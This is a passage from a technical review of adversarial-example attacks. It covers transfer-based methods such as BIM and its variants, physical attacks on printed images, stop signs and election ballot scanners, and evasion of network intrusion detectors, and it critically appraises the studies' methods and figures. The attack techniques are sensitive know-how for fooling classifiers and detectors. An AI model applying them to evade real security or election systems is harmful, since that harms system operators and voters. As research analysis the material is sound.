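| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
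| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

BIM also did better in all four comparisons when the attack averaged the networks' probabilities or losses, although averaging their logits gave the best transfer. These results fit the analogy with training, where more data reduces overfitting. They also show that an attack can be both stronger on its surrogates and better at transferring.

Targeted examples are much harder to transfer. Dong and colleagues attacked six networks at once, using ε = 48, three times the usual budget, and counted how often the held-out network gave the chosen label. For Inception v3, the rate was 0.5% with FGSM, 9.0% with BIM and 17.6% with momentum. The rate stayed below 1% for all three defended networks with every attack.

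### The 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) that tested these attacks against defences other people had built. Entrants submitted programs, and the attackers could not query the defences. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, with ε set at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch of 100, and ran every defence on the altered images. Each program had 500 seconds per batch. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

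Dong's team won both attack tracks by adding momentum to the iterative method. Their untargeted entry ran ten iterations against eight networks at once and fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average. FGSM, the best of the organisers' own untargeted attacks, fooled them 34.6% of the time and came 44th.

Sangxia Huang came second with 77.7%, using iterated FGSM without momentum. Huang's attack also used an ensemble and averaged the gradient over several randomly distorted copies of the image. Its lowest success rate against any defence was 34.1%, compared with 13.6% for the winning attack, which used momentum. An iterated attack could therefore transfer without momentum.

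The defences were partly familiar to the attackers, however, because many entrants built on the same widely used networks. For example, the second-placed defence used an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 that was also in the winning attack's ensemble. In the targeted track, the winners saw no transfer in their own tests, so they attacked networks they expected others to use. That guess probably accounts for much of their 40.2% score.

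The second-placed defence also drew on the overfitting explanation. Its designers reasoned that if an iterated attack fits one network too closely, a small distortion should spoil it. They resized each image at random, padded it with a random border of zeros, and averaged the predictions over 30 such versions. With this defence, the network classified 92.4% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 77.3% without the random changes.

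### What later variants add to BIM

Most later attacks keep BIM's signed step and its clipping, and change the gradient that goes into them. Four of the best-known variants work as follows:

- **Nesterov steps** compute the gradient at x_t + α · μ · g_t, the point towards which momentum is already carrying the image. The attack can then correct its course a step earlier.
- **Input diversity** resizes and pads the image at random before each gradient computation. Members of the team behind the second-placed defence introduced this attack, which uses the same kind of distortion.
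- **Translation invariance** looks for a change that works on slightly shifted copies of the image. To avoid computing a gradient for each copy, it blurs the gradient of the original with a Gaussian kernel W and steps along sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ).
- **Variance tuning** samples random points near the current image and adds a correction V to the gradient, where V is the average gradient at those points minus the gradient at the image itself.

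Variance tuning, in the form that Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) give in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, uses the average gradient over the image's neighbourhood, because the gradient at the image itself cancels out. Input diversity averages gradients over distorted images, translation invariance over shifted images, and momentum over successive steps. This averaging reduces the influence of any feature of the loss that exists only at one exact point on one network.

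### Comparing the variants under one setting

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings, because many papers had compared a new attack only with weak or outdated ones. For the untargeted attacks in the table, they used 1,000 images, ε = 16/255, ten iterations with α = 1.6/255, and a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table averages their results over seven other undefended networks and five defences. All the variants listed below "BIM with momentum" also use momentum.

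| Attack | Undefended networks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| BIM | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| BIM with momentum | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| Nesterov steps | 37.6% | 31.4% |
| Translation invariance | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| Input diversity | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| Variance tuning | 54.6% | 40.8% |

Plain BIM transferred worst of all 27 gradient-based attacks in the comparison. Adding Nesterov steps to momentum improved transfer only a little, while variance tuning and input diversity improved it a lot. Translation invariance lowered success against undefended networks and raised it against the defences, so testing on only one kind of target would have been misleading. Wang and colleagues also found that several attacks published after variance tuning did not beat it.

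The strongest recent attacks transfer much better. OPS, for example, applies many transformations and random perturbations when it computes the gradient, and it averaged 96.5% on the undefended networks and 82.0% on the defences. Poor transfer is therefore no longer much protection for an image classifier. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) covers 98 undefended and 92 defended models and tests nine attacks, including OPS but not plain BIM.

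How often adversarial examples transfer depends on the target's design as well as the attack. BIM examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time. They fooled ViT, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, only 7.5% of the time.

Attacks that run for the same number of iterations can require different amounts of computation. Variance tuning computes gradients at many points in each iteration, while plain BIM computes only one gradient. Suya and colleagues argue that a real attacker cares about success within a given time, and they found that some attacks reach higher success rates when a time limit replaces the limit on iterations. Wang and colleagues likewise ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use. Their benchmark compares the variants fairly as ten-iteration attacks, but it doesn't show how well BIM could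 do with larger steps or more iterations.

### Step size, iteration count and loss

In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) attacked a ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255, varying the step size α and the number of iterations separately. With α fixed, more iterations raised BIM's transfer rate until it levelled off. A larger α also raised the rate when the number of iterations was fixed, especially in short runs. Given enough iterations, BIM transferred better than FGSM. They concluded that the usual runs had too few iterations, whereas the overfitting account implies that they had too many.

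They also found a close positive correlation between transfer and the L2 size of BIM's change. This supports the explanation that short runs leave too many pixels far from the edge of the box. But size can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM already makes almost the largest change the box allows, and BIM still overtook it.

Comparing the study's results with the benchmark's suggests that the settings have a large effect. Both studies used adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50, with the same ε and the same kind of 1,000-image dataset.

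| Target | FGSM (Wang and colleagues) | BIM, 10 steps of 1.6/255 (Wang and colleagues) | BIM with momentum, 10 steps of 1.6/255 (Wang and colleagues) | BIM, 20 steps of 4/255 (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% | 76.4% |
| MobileNet v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% | 77.3% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% | 34.8% |

With twice as many steps, each of them longer, plain BIM overtook FGSM on all three targets and beat the ten-step momentum attack by about 20 points on two of them. The comparison is rough because the trained copies of the networks may differ and Zhang and colleagues used a variant of VGG-16. But the gap is too large to ignore, and it is in the direction their own controlled test predicts.

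The choice of loss matters less for untargeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a relative version, which subtracts the average cross-entropy over all K labels:

RCE(x, y) = J(x, y) − (1/K) · Σ J(x, k), summed over all labels k

The gradient of the new loss with respect to the logits is 1/K for every wrong label and 1/K − 1 for the correct one, where K is the number of labels. These values never change, so the attack keeps pushing the correct label down without favouring the nearest wrong label. Against VGG-16, this raised plain BIM's success rate only from 76.4% to 78.5%, but the correct label's average rank fell from about 41st to 81st. The gain in success rate was much larger for targeted attacks. In one that combined momentum, input diversity and translation invariance, the new loss raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 26.5% to 59.8%.

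Overfitting still occurs in longer runs. *LGV* (2022) found that BIM on a single ordinary surrogate transferred best at around 50 iterations for all eight targets. With a set of networks collected during extra training as the surrogate, success against two Inception targets was already falling by 50 iterations. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) reports that increasing iterations from 10 to 50 raised success against undefended networks by an average of 6.9%. Against defended networks, an attack that combined momentum, input diversity and translation invariance first improved with more iterations and then got worse. The best number of iterations therefore depends on the surrogate and the target, but overfitting is a weak explanation for why ten steps of ε/10 transfer worse than a single step of ε.

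## Printed and photographed images

In the experiments described so far, the altered pixel values went straight into the network. An attacker who shows a printed picture to a camera has less control, because the ink, light and lens change those values again before they reach the network. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested this kind of attack in the 2016 paper that introduced BIM. Printing and photographing the images weakened their iterated attacks more than it weakened FGSM.

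### The 2016 experiment

Kurakin and colleagues used their full access to an Inception v3 network to alter images. They printed each one beside its clean original at 600 dots per inch on an office printer, then photographed the pages by hand with a phone. QR codes in the corners of each page let a program correct the perspective and crop every picture to its original size. The program discarded any photo in which it couldn't read all four codes, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images. They took the photos in normal indoor light with the camera pointing roughly straight at the page, and deliberately left the exact lighting, angle and distance uncontrolled.

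Each condition used 102 images, picked either at random or by a filter. An image passed the filter if the network labeled the clean version correctly and the digital attack both pushed the correct label out of the top five and gave a wrong label a probability of at least 0.8. An attacker with access to the model can run this check before printing.

To measure how many attacks the photograph undid, the paper defines the destruction rate:

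d = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)] · C(T(X_adv)) / Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)]

Both sums run over all the images. X is a clean image, X_adv is its altered version and T is the transformation, here printing and photographing. C is 1 if the network gives the true label and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly and the attack makes it mislabel 50 of those 80. Only those 50 count toward the destruction rate. If the network labels 20 of them correctly after they are printed and photographed, the rate is 20/50, or 40%.

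| Attack | ε | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, chosen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| FGSM | 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| FGSM | 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| FGSM | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| BIM | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| BIM | 8 | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| BIM | 4 | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| BIM | 2 | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| BIM, least likely label | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| BIM, least likely label | 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% |

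For random images at ε = 16, the destruction rates of FGSM and BIM are each based on only about 50 fooled images. The gap between them is still too large to be due to chance, but the gap of under six points at ε = 4 could easily be due to chance.

A low destruction rate also doesn't prove that the attack caused every remaining error, because the network misclassified many photographs of clean images too. For random images at ε = 16, accuracy fell from 79.8% on photographs of clean images to 36.4% on photographs of adversarial images with FGSM, from 72.9% to 49.0% with BIM, and from 71.1% to 60.0% with the least-likely-class variant. That variant reduced accuracy the least in photographs, although it was the strongest of the three on digital images, where it left only 1% accuracy.

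### Why confident successes did worse

Choosing images on which the attack had already worked helped FGSM but hurt BIM, which Kurakin and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that an iterated attack often reaches very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", in which each pixel's change depends on the exact values of the others. Printing slightly disturbs all these values, so the combination stops working. Requiring a confidence of 0.8 would then select the BIM images that depend most on such combinations. FGSM computes all its changes at once from the clean image, so it cannot adjust them to one another.

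This explanation resembles the one that attributes poor transfer to overfitting to one model, and the evidence for it has a similar weakness. FGSM's total change is larger than BIM's, so it may simply be harder to erase. The experiment did not distinguish between these two explanations.

The two attacks were also tested on different sets of chosen images. At ε = 16, the network recognised 93.3% of the clean photographs in BIM's set but only 81.8% in FGSM's, so photographs of FGSM's images were harder to recognise, whether or not the images had been altered. This lowers FGSM's destruction rate but can't account for the 55-point gap.

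### Blur, noise and compression

To find out which part of printing and photographing destroyed adversarial examples, Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler transformations to 1,000 random images at ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of FGSM and BIM examples and less than 20% of least-likely-class examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterated attacks. FGSM examples survived best overall, as they had when printed and photographed.

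Brightness matters less than blur, probably because brightening a picture preserves the differences an attack creates between neighbouring pixels. If an attack raises one pixel by 8 and lowers its neighbour by 8, brightening the whole picture leaves the difference of 16 between the two changes intact, but a blur that averages the two pixels removes it. JPEG compression also discards fine detail.

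The study used one printer, one phone and flat sheets of paper, and the cropping program removed most of the effect of viewing angle. But the study did not adapt the attacks to the camera, so the results are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. In a demonstration with a phone app, some printed images also fooled a different model, but the paper gives no success rate.

### The objection from moving cameras

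A car's camera captures a road sign from many distances, and an attack that works at one distance may fail at another. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested this with printed stop signs and YOLO, an object detector, which must both find and label objects in a scene. They used a large perturbation for FGSM, ε = 51 out of 255, and ran BIM for 20 steps of size 10.

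From half a metre, the destruction rate was 78% for FGSM and 32% for BIM, the reverse of the 2016 ranking. BIM may have survived better because its steps in this test were large enough to reach the perturbation limit of 51 in six iterations. From 1.5 metres, the rates were 82% for FGSM and 86% for BIM. YOLO detected 27% of the BIM signs and 28% of the clean ones at that distance, so the attack had almost no effect, but the detector also missed most clean prints.

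In a road test, a car with a camera on its windscreen drove towards altered stop signs. The detector mistook one sign for a sports ball in two frames and otherwise treated the altered signs much like the clean ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could still stop by taking a majority vote over successive frames. They acknowledged a weakness in their attack, much of which was directed at parts of YOLO's output unrelated to the stop sign.

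### Averaging over transformations

OpenAI published a reply within days. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile: enlarging an altered picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 was enough to restore the correct label. But an attacker can include such changes in the optimisation. The method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), replaces the gradient at one image with an average over many transformed copies. In BIM's notation, with m random transformations t₁ to t_m, the update becomes:

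X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N + α · sign( (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓJ(tᵢ(X_N), y) ) }

The attack draws new transformations at each step. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 0.04 in the original view and −0.02, −0.03 and −0.02 in three others. Plain BIM would brighten the pixel because it uses only the first value, but the EOT version darkens it because the average is −0.0075. Averaging tends to favor changes that help in most views over those that help in only one.

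The transformations must allow the gradient to pass through. Rotation, scaling and brightness changes can all be written as t(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a constant. The gradient with respect to x is then the transpose of A times the gradient at the transformed image. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treat the rendering of a three-dimensional object in the same way, with x as its surface pattern. They aim at a chosen label and use a penalty on visible colour differences instead of a fixed ε:

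maximise the average over t of [ log p(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

x′ is the altered image or pattern, and LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the colour differences people perceive. A larger λ makes the change less visible.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested 1,000 altered images, each under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the network gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. The paper also tested a 3D-printed turtle and baseball, designed using transformations that included camera noise, lighting and colour errors in printing. In 100 photographs of each from many angles, the network called the turtle a rifle 82% of the time and the baseball an espresso 59% of the time. It recognised the turtle in 2% of photographs and the baseball in 10%.

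EOT therefore removes much of the fragility seen in the 2016 experiment. However, a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object, and some of the altered images had visible changes. The method is also not guaranteed to work under conditions outside the range of transformations used.

### From classifiers to detectors

The dispute then moved to detectors. Evtimov and colleagues had fooled sign classifiers by altering stop signs with posters and stickers. The earlier critics replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), reporting that the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN recognised those signs about as well as real ones. The classifiers had received pictures already cropped to the sign and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate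 the sign first and seldom draws its box accurately, so the altered pattern reaches the labelling stage shifted and rescaled.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) then used EOT to attack Faster R-CNN directly. They placed their printed signs beside a real stop sign in a car park and drove towards them at 5 to 15 miles per hour. The detector found the real sign in every frame. One printed sign was designed to be detected as a person. The detector recognised it as a stop sign in one of 405 frames, labelled it a person in 190 and detected nothing there in 214.

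Lu and colleagues had written that there was no evidence yet that anyone could build a physical example that fools a detector. Chen and colleagues' test provided some, but the conditions favoured the attacker. They had full access to the detector and recoloured the red part of the sign so heavily that a person would probably notice. With a fainter version of the same sign, the success rate in indoor photographs fell from 87% to 13%. The attack also transferred poorly to other detectors. Six of the seven tested found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of a third sign, which was made without a target label.

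*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether the stop-sign scenario justifies research on tiny changes. An attacker can deface a sign as visibly as they like, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This weakens the case for restricting road-sign attacks to small ε, but the argument doesn't apply where someone inspects the object.

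### Printed ballots in 2025 and 2026

A voter handles a paper ballot before a machine reads it, so an attack that alters the ballot's image has to work after printing and scanning. Mahmood and colleagues used Auto-PGD at ε = 16/255 to alter 500 images of empty ballot bubbles for each of six classifiers, then printed and scanned them. Before printing, every classifier read every altered bubble as filled. After printing and scanning, accuracy was 0% for a simple linear model, 13.6% and 84.4% for two transformers, and 96.2%, 100% and 100% for three convolutional networks.

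How vulnerable a classifier was to digital adversarial images therefore did not reliably predict how vulnerable it was to printed ones. Laser printers reproduce grey as patterns of black dots, which disturbs small changes in brightness. The attack did not account for the printer or for the network that cleaned up each scan before classification, so an attack that modelled both might do better.

Even a low success rate could change the result of an election. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a race that stands at 41.5% to 39.5%, with 12% of ballots left blank. If every ballot carries the altered bubble and 10% of these bubbles register as votes, the leader falls behind, 40.2% to 40.7%. The calculation assumes that 30% of voters whose ballots the machine flags for a double vote submit them anyway.

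In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six iterated attacks and 144,000 printed examples. Six election-security experts judged how large each change could be without becoming noticeable. The table shows accuracy before and after printing for three of the attacks. The L1 attack limits the sum of all the changes, so it can alter a few pixels strongly.

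| Classifier | L∞, digital | L∞, printed | L2, digital | L2, printed | L1, digital | L1, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 94.6% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Half of the bubbles were empty and half were filled, so a score near 50% usually means that the attack turned the empty ones into votes but could not erase the filled ones. Printing completely undid the L∞ attack, the kind BIM uses, on two networks that it had fooled every time in digital form. The L1 attack did best on paper against three of the four classifiers. Kamal and colleagues also found that attacks were not more successful when the printed changes matched the digital ones more closely.

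### Modelling the printer and the camera

Other recent work models more of the physical process during optimisation. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) designs printed patches to mislead robots. The attack photographs a printed colour chart with the robot's own camera and fits a formula that predicts how each colour will look. It also simulates perspective and uses EOT to account for changes in lighting and camera noise. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) measures which colours a particular printer can produce instead of assuming a fixed palette, as earlier attacks did.

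*The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that altered traffic signs fooled a classifier less often as the camera moved away, even when the attacker had full access to the classifier. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that evaluation methods have not kept up with the attacks.

The way a study counts success can also hide how often an attack fails. *CAAP* (2026) tests printed patches against palmprint recognition and takes 20 photographs per person for each type of attack. It counts an attack on a person as successful if any of the 20 photographs fools the system. If each photograph had an independent 10% chance of fooling the system, the attack would count as successful for about 88% of people.

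## Experiments on network-traffic datasets, including IoT traffic

By 2018 researchers were testing intrusion detectors with attacks from image research, usually by altering rows of flow statistics in public datasets. The detectors' accuracy typically fell sharply. Many papers leave out the settings needed to compare attacks, and most count any wrong label as a successful attack, whether or not the malicious traffic would have escaped detection.

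### First tests on NSL-KDD

Wang (2018), in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, attacked a neural network that classified records from NSL-KDD, an older traffic dataset. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), the dataset has more than 125,000 training records and 22,000 test records. Each record has 41 features, or 121 when each category has its own column. A little over half the records are attacks, of four types that were common when the dataset appeared, and the normal traffic does not represent modern networks.

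BIM was not among Wang's attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a systematic review, lists four:

- FGSM
- JSMA, which changes only the few features with the most influence on the output
- DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear near the input and steps to the nearest boundary between labels
- the attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a very small change that causes an error

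In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*, a later study of connected devices, Ibitoye, Shafiq and Matrawy (2019) found that the network's accuracy on denial-of-service attacks fell from 93% to as low as 24%.

Wang also examined which features the attacks used. According to the review, JSMA was the most realistic of the four attacks because it altered only a small range of features. In another experiment the review describes, FGSM changed 100% of the features and JSMA changed about 6% on average, and the researchers concluded that FGSM was unsuitable for evading a detector. The same objection applies to BIM because it also changes every feature with a non-zero slope.

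These first experiments changed numbers in a table. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* classifies both Wang's attacks and a 2018 FGSM test by Warzyński and Kołaczek as changes to feature vectors.

### BIM on simulated smart-device traffic

Ibitoye and colleagues objected that NSL-KDD was more than a decade old and might not resemble traffic from the internet of things (IoT), meaning connected devices such as cameras and household appliances. They used the BoT-IoT dataset instead, and believed their study was the first of adversarial examples against a deep-learning detector for IoT networks.

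The experiment used a published subset of about 3.6 million records from the full dataset of over 72 million. The detector was a small feedforward network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. It classified traffic as normal, denial of service (DoS), distributed denial of service (DDoS), reconnaissance or theft. A DoS attack floods its target with traffic, and a DDoS attack does so from many machines at once.

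They ran FGSM, BIM and PGD with full access to the network, using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. All three attacks were untargeted.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| FGSM | 24% |
| BIM | 18% |
| PGD | 31% |

The falls are large, but the paper does not give ε, the step size or the number of iterations for any attack, so a reader can't tell how much the attacks changed the records.

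The ranking is also odd because PGD was weaker than both FGSM and BIM. BIM beat FGSM, as it should at the same ε, but an iterated attack that does worse than a single step usually has a fault in its settings. The paper describes PGD as a variation of FGSM that omits FGSM's random start, although FGSM has no random start and PGD adds one. *A State-of-the-Art Review on IoT botnet Attack Detection* (Al-Othman, Alkasassbeh and AL-Haj Baddar, 2020) repeats the mistake in its summary of the experiment. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, describes the difference correctly.

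Without a random start, PGD is the same algorithm as BIM, so equal settings would have given equal accuracy in Ibitoye and colleagues' experiment. The 13-point gap therefore means the two runs differed in some way the paper doesn't report. They may have used different budgets or step sizes, or PGD may have started from a random point after all and taken too few steps. All three attacks can damage this detector, but these results don't establish which is strongest.

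### Faults in the data

The paper's counts of records reveal how uneven the data are.

| Label | Training records | Test records | Share of test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 1,541,315 | 385,309 | 52.5% |
| DoS | 13,201,485 (as printed) | 330,112 | 45.0% |
| Reconnaissance | 72,919 | 18,163 | 2.5% |
| Normal | 370 | 107 | 0.015% |
| Theft | 65 | 14 | 0.002% |

The DoS training figure is larger than the whole subset, so it must be a misprint. Al-Othman and colleagues give the subset's size as 477 normal records and 3,668,045 attack records. Subtracting all the other counts from that total leaves 1,320,148, which is the printed number without its last digit.

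A detector that labelled every record DDoS would score 52.5%, far above the network's accuracy under any of the three attacks. One that separated DDoS from DoS perfectly but recognised nothing else would score 97.5%, more than the network scored with no attack. Misclassifying all 107 normal records would lower accuracy by only 0.015 percentage points. The network's 95.1% accuracy with no attack therefore gives almost no information about whether it could recognise normal traffic, which would make up most of the traffic in a real network.

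This problem is common in work on BoT-IoT. Al-Othman and colleagues found that few studies addressed the imbalance and most used accuracy as their main measure. They warn that accuracy gives a false sense of how well detection works, and they call for other measures, especially the false positive rate. With 107 normal test records, each false alarm would raise that rate by almost one percentage point.

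The list of features also includes pkSeqID, a number that identifies each row. If rows were numbered in the order of capture and each attack had its own session, the row number would largely reveal the label. The network could then score well without learning what an attack looks like, and a small change to the row number, which an intruder can't control, could fool it. The text mentions ten features but the table lists eleven, so the identifier may not have been an input to the network. The record's start time, also in the table, could reveal the label in the same way.

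### Why lower accuracy does not mean evasion

On BoT-IoT, the easiest mistake for an untargeted attack to cause is probably confusing DoS with DDoS. An attack that only swapped those two labels could reduce accuracy to 2.5%, but the detector would still raise an alarm for every flood.

Ibitoye and colleagues said they aimed to make the detector unreliable rather than to obtain any particular label. But they don't report how many attack records the detector labelled "normal", so the fall from 95.1% to 18% can't be converted into an evasion rate. A targeted version of BIM, aimed at "normal" and run only on attack records, would have measured that rate directly.

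### Self-normalising networks and unscaled features

The same study compared the feedforward network with a self-normalising one of the same size. A self-normalising network keeps the outputs of each layer close to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops signals from dying out or growing as they pass through many layers. It does this with an activation function (the non-linear step after each weighted sum) called SELU:

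SELU(z) = 1.051 · z if z > 0, and 1.758 · (eᶻ − 1) otherwise

The ordinary network used ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The self-normalising network also started from different random weights and used a matching form of dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training.

It was less accurate on unaltered records but lost less accuracy under attack. The paper shows these results only in charts and leaves explaining them to future work. The activation function, starting weights and dropout changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

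In a second comparison, Ibitoye and colleagues removed feature scaling. Both networks became less accurate on unaltered data but more resistant to the attacks, and the researchers concluded that scaling makes a detector more vulnerable. A simpler explanation is that the attack may have barely changed the unscaled data. For a packet rate that ranges from 0 to 10,000 per second, an ε of 0.1 allows a change of 1,000 packets per second on data scaled from 0 to 1, but only a tenth of a packet per second on unscaled data. The paper doesn't mention adjusting ε for each feature. Without that adjustment, the attack was thousands of times weaker on unscaled features like this one.

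### A better-documented comparison of one step and many

Raj and colleagues report the attack settings that the 2019 study omits. They call their iterated attack PGD, but it is BIM because it starts from the original record and clips after every step. It takes 40 steps of size ε/4, although a feature needs only four to reach the edge of its allowed range. They measure ε in standard deviations of each feature.

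They attacked two neural networks directly. One is an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, though here each record is a sequence of length one. They call the other a convolutional network (CNN), although its six layers are fully connected. They also tested a random forest, which classifies by a vote among many decision trees. It has no gradient, so they gave it the records they had altered to fool the CNN. The table shows accuracy on 246,283 test records.

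| Attack | ε | CNN | LSTM | Random forest (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| BIM | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| BIM | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| BIM | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

BIM lowered the accuracy of the two neural networks by 9 to 22 points more than FGSM did at every budget. This is good evidence that iterating strengthens attacks on flow records when the attacker has full access to the model and the steps are long enough.

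The cause of the random forest's collapse is less clear. Raj and colleagues attribute it to the forest's sharp thresholds, since a tiny change to one feature can send a record down a different branch. But the features include the flow's identifier and a timestamp, so the forest may have learned when each attack took place. It would then be very accurate on unaltered records but could fail when the timestamps changed. Repeating the experiment without those two features would test this.

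The forest's accuracy under attack is also very close to 26.9%, the share of benign records in the test set. A model that labelled every record benign would have that accuracy and a weighted F1 score of 0.114. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct and the share of attacks that raise an alarm into one number between 0 and 1.) The forest's F1 at ε = 0.01 was 0.116. If the forest was labelling nearly everything benign, the altered records would have evaded it almost completely. But the paper contradicts this by reporting that recognition of benign traffic "essentially failed completely", and it includes no table of the labels the attacked records received.

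Some of the other measurements are unreliable. The ARP spoofing class has only one test record. The paper also reports what it calls CLEVER scores, which are supposed to estimate the smallest change that would fool a model, but it computes them as the average distance between pairs of records in the same class. This calculation doesn't involve a model, so the scores can't measure how robust a model is.

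### Shallow networks with fewer features

In the largest of these experiments, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations against FGSM, BIM and PGD to find out whether a detector's design can protect it without any added defence. Matrawy also co-wrote the 2019 BoT-IoT study.

They used a version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a general network-traffic dataset, that corrects errors in the original features and labels. They removed flow identifiers and timestamps, kept raw addresses out of the inputs, and computed the scaling from the training data alone. These steps avoid several of the faults described above. After encoding, each record had 123 features.

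The experiments varied four things:

- the number of hidden layers, from one to five
- the number of features, from the 12 most informative to all 123
- the activation function: ReLU, ELU or tanh
- whether training used dropout

Attack success rose with depth for all three attacks, and BIM and PGD generally did better than FGSM. The five networks have layers of 64 to 512 neurons, so they may differ in width as well as depth. Dropout made little difference.

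More features generally made the attacks more successful, as the background section's arithmetic for linear models predicts. With the same average weight, 123 features allow about four times the shift that 30 do. But at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, the attacks were more successful with 12 features than with 30. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that when a model has only a few important features, any change disturbs a feature it depends on.

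The recommended design has one hidden layer and uses about 30 features and ReLU activation. On unaltered traffic, it had an F1 of 0.995 and took 8 seconds to train. The five-layer network with all 123 features had an F1 of 0.998 and took 37 seconds.

They then compared this undefended network with adversarially trained networks that had four or five hidden layers and used all the features. At ε = 0.5, the largest budget in the comparison, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time on the shallow, undefended network. Attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time on the deeper networks with ReLU, and almost always on those with ELU or tanh.

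### What the comparison leaves out

The two sides of this comparison differ in depth, number of features and training. One small undefended network did better than several large defended ones, but this doesn't show that good design can replace adversarial training, because nobody trained the shallow 30-feature network on adversarial examples. Such training might have improved it further or made it worse, as PGD training did to Mądry and colleagues' small digit classifier.

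The paper doesn't describe the adversarial training either. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at one fixed ε resisted only that ε, so a deep network trained at a small ε would probably fail at 0.5. The paper also omits the attacks' step size and number of iterations. If the attacks ran with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's current defaults, BIM and PGD were the same attack, and the agreement between them adds no evidence.

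The success rate counts any change from a correct label to a wrong one, although the attacker's stated goal is to pass malicious traffic off as benign. Assuming two labels, the accuracy, precision and recall the paper reports for unaltered traffic are consistent with each other only if about 6% of the test records are malicious. If elShehaby and Matrawy attacked the whole test set, most of their successes could be benign records misclassified as malicious. A separate success rate for malicious records would show how often the attack achieved its stated goal.

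### Is it robustness or gradient masking?

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. ReLU has a slope of exactly zero for negative inputs, so neurons in that state pass no gradient back to the attacker. They present this as a strength, but a masked gradient hides adversarial examples without removing them. An attack that uses no gradients, or one that transfers from a tanh network, might find many examples that BIM missed. The study ran neither.

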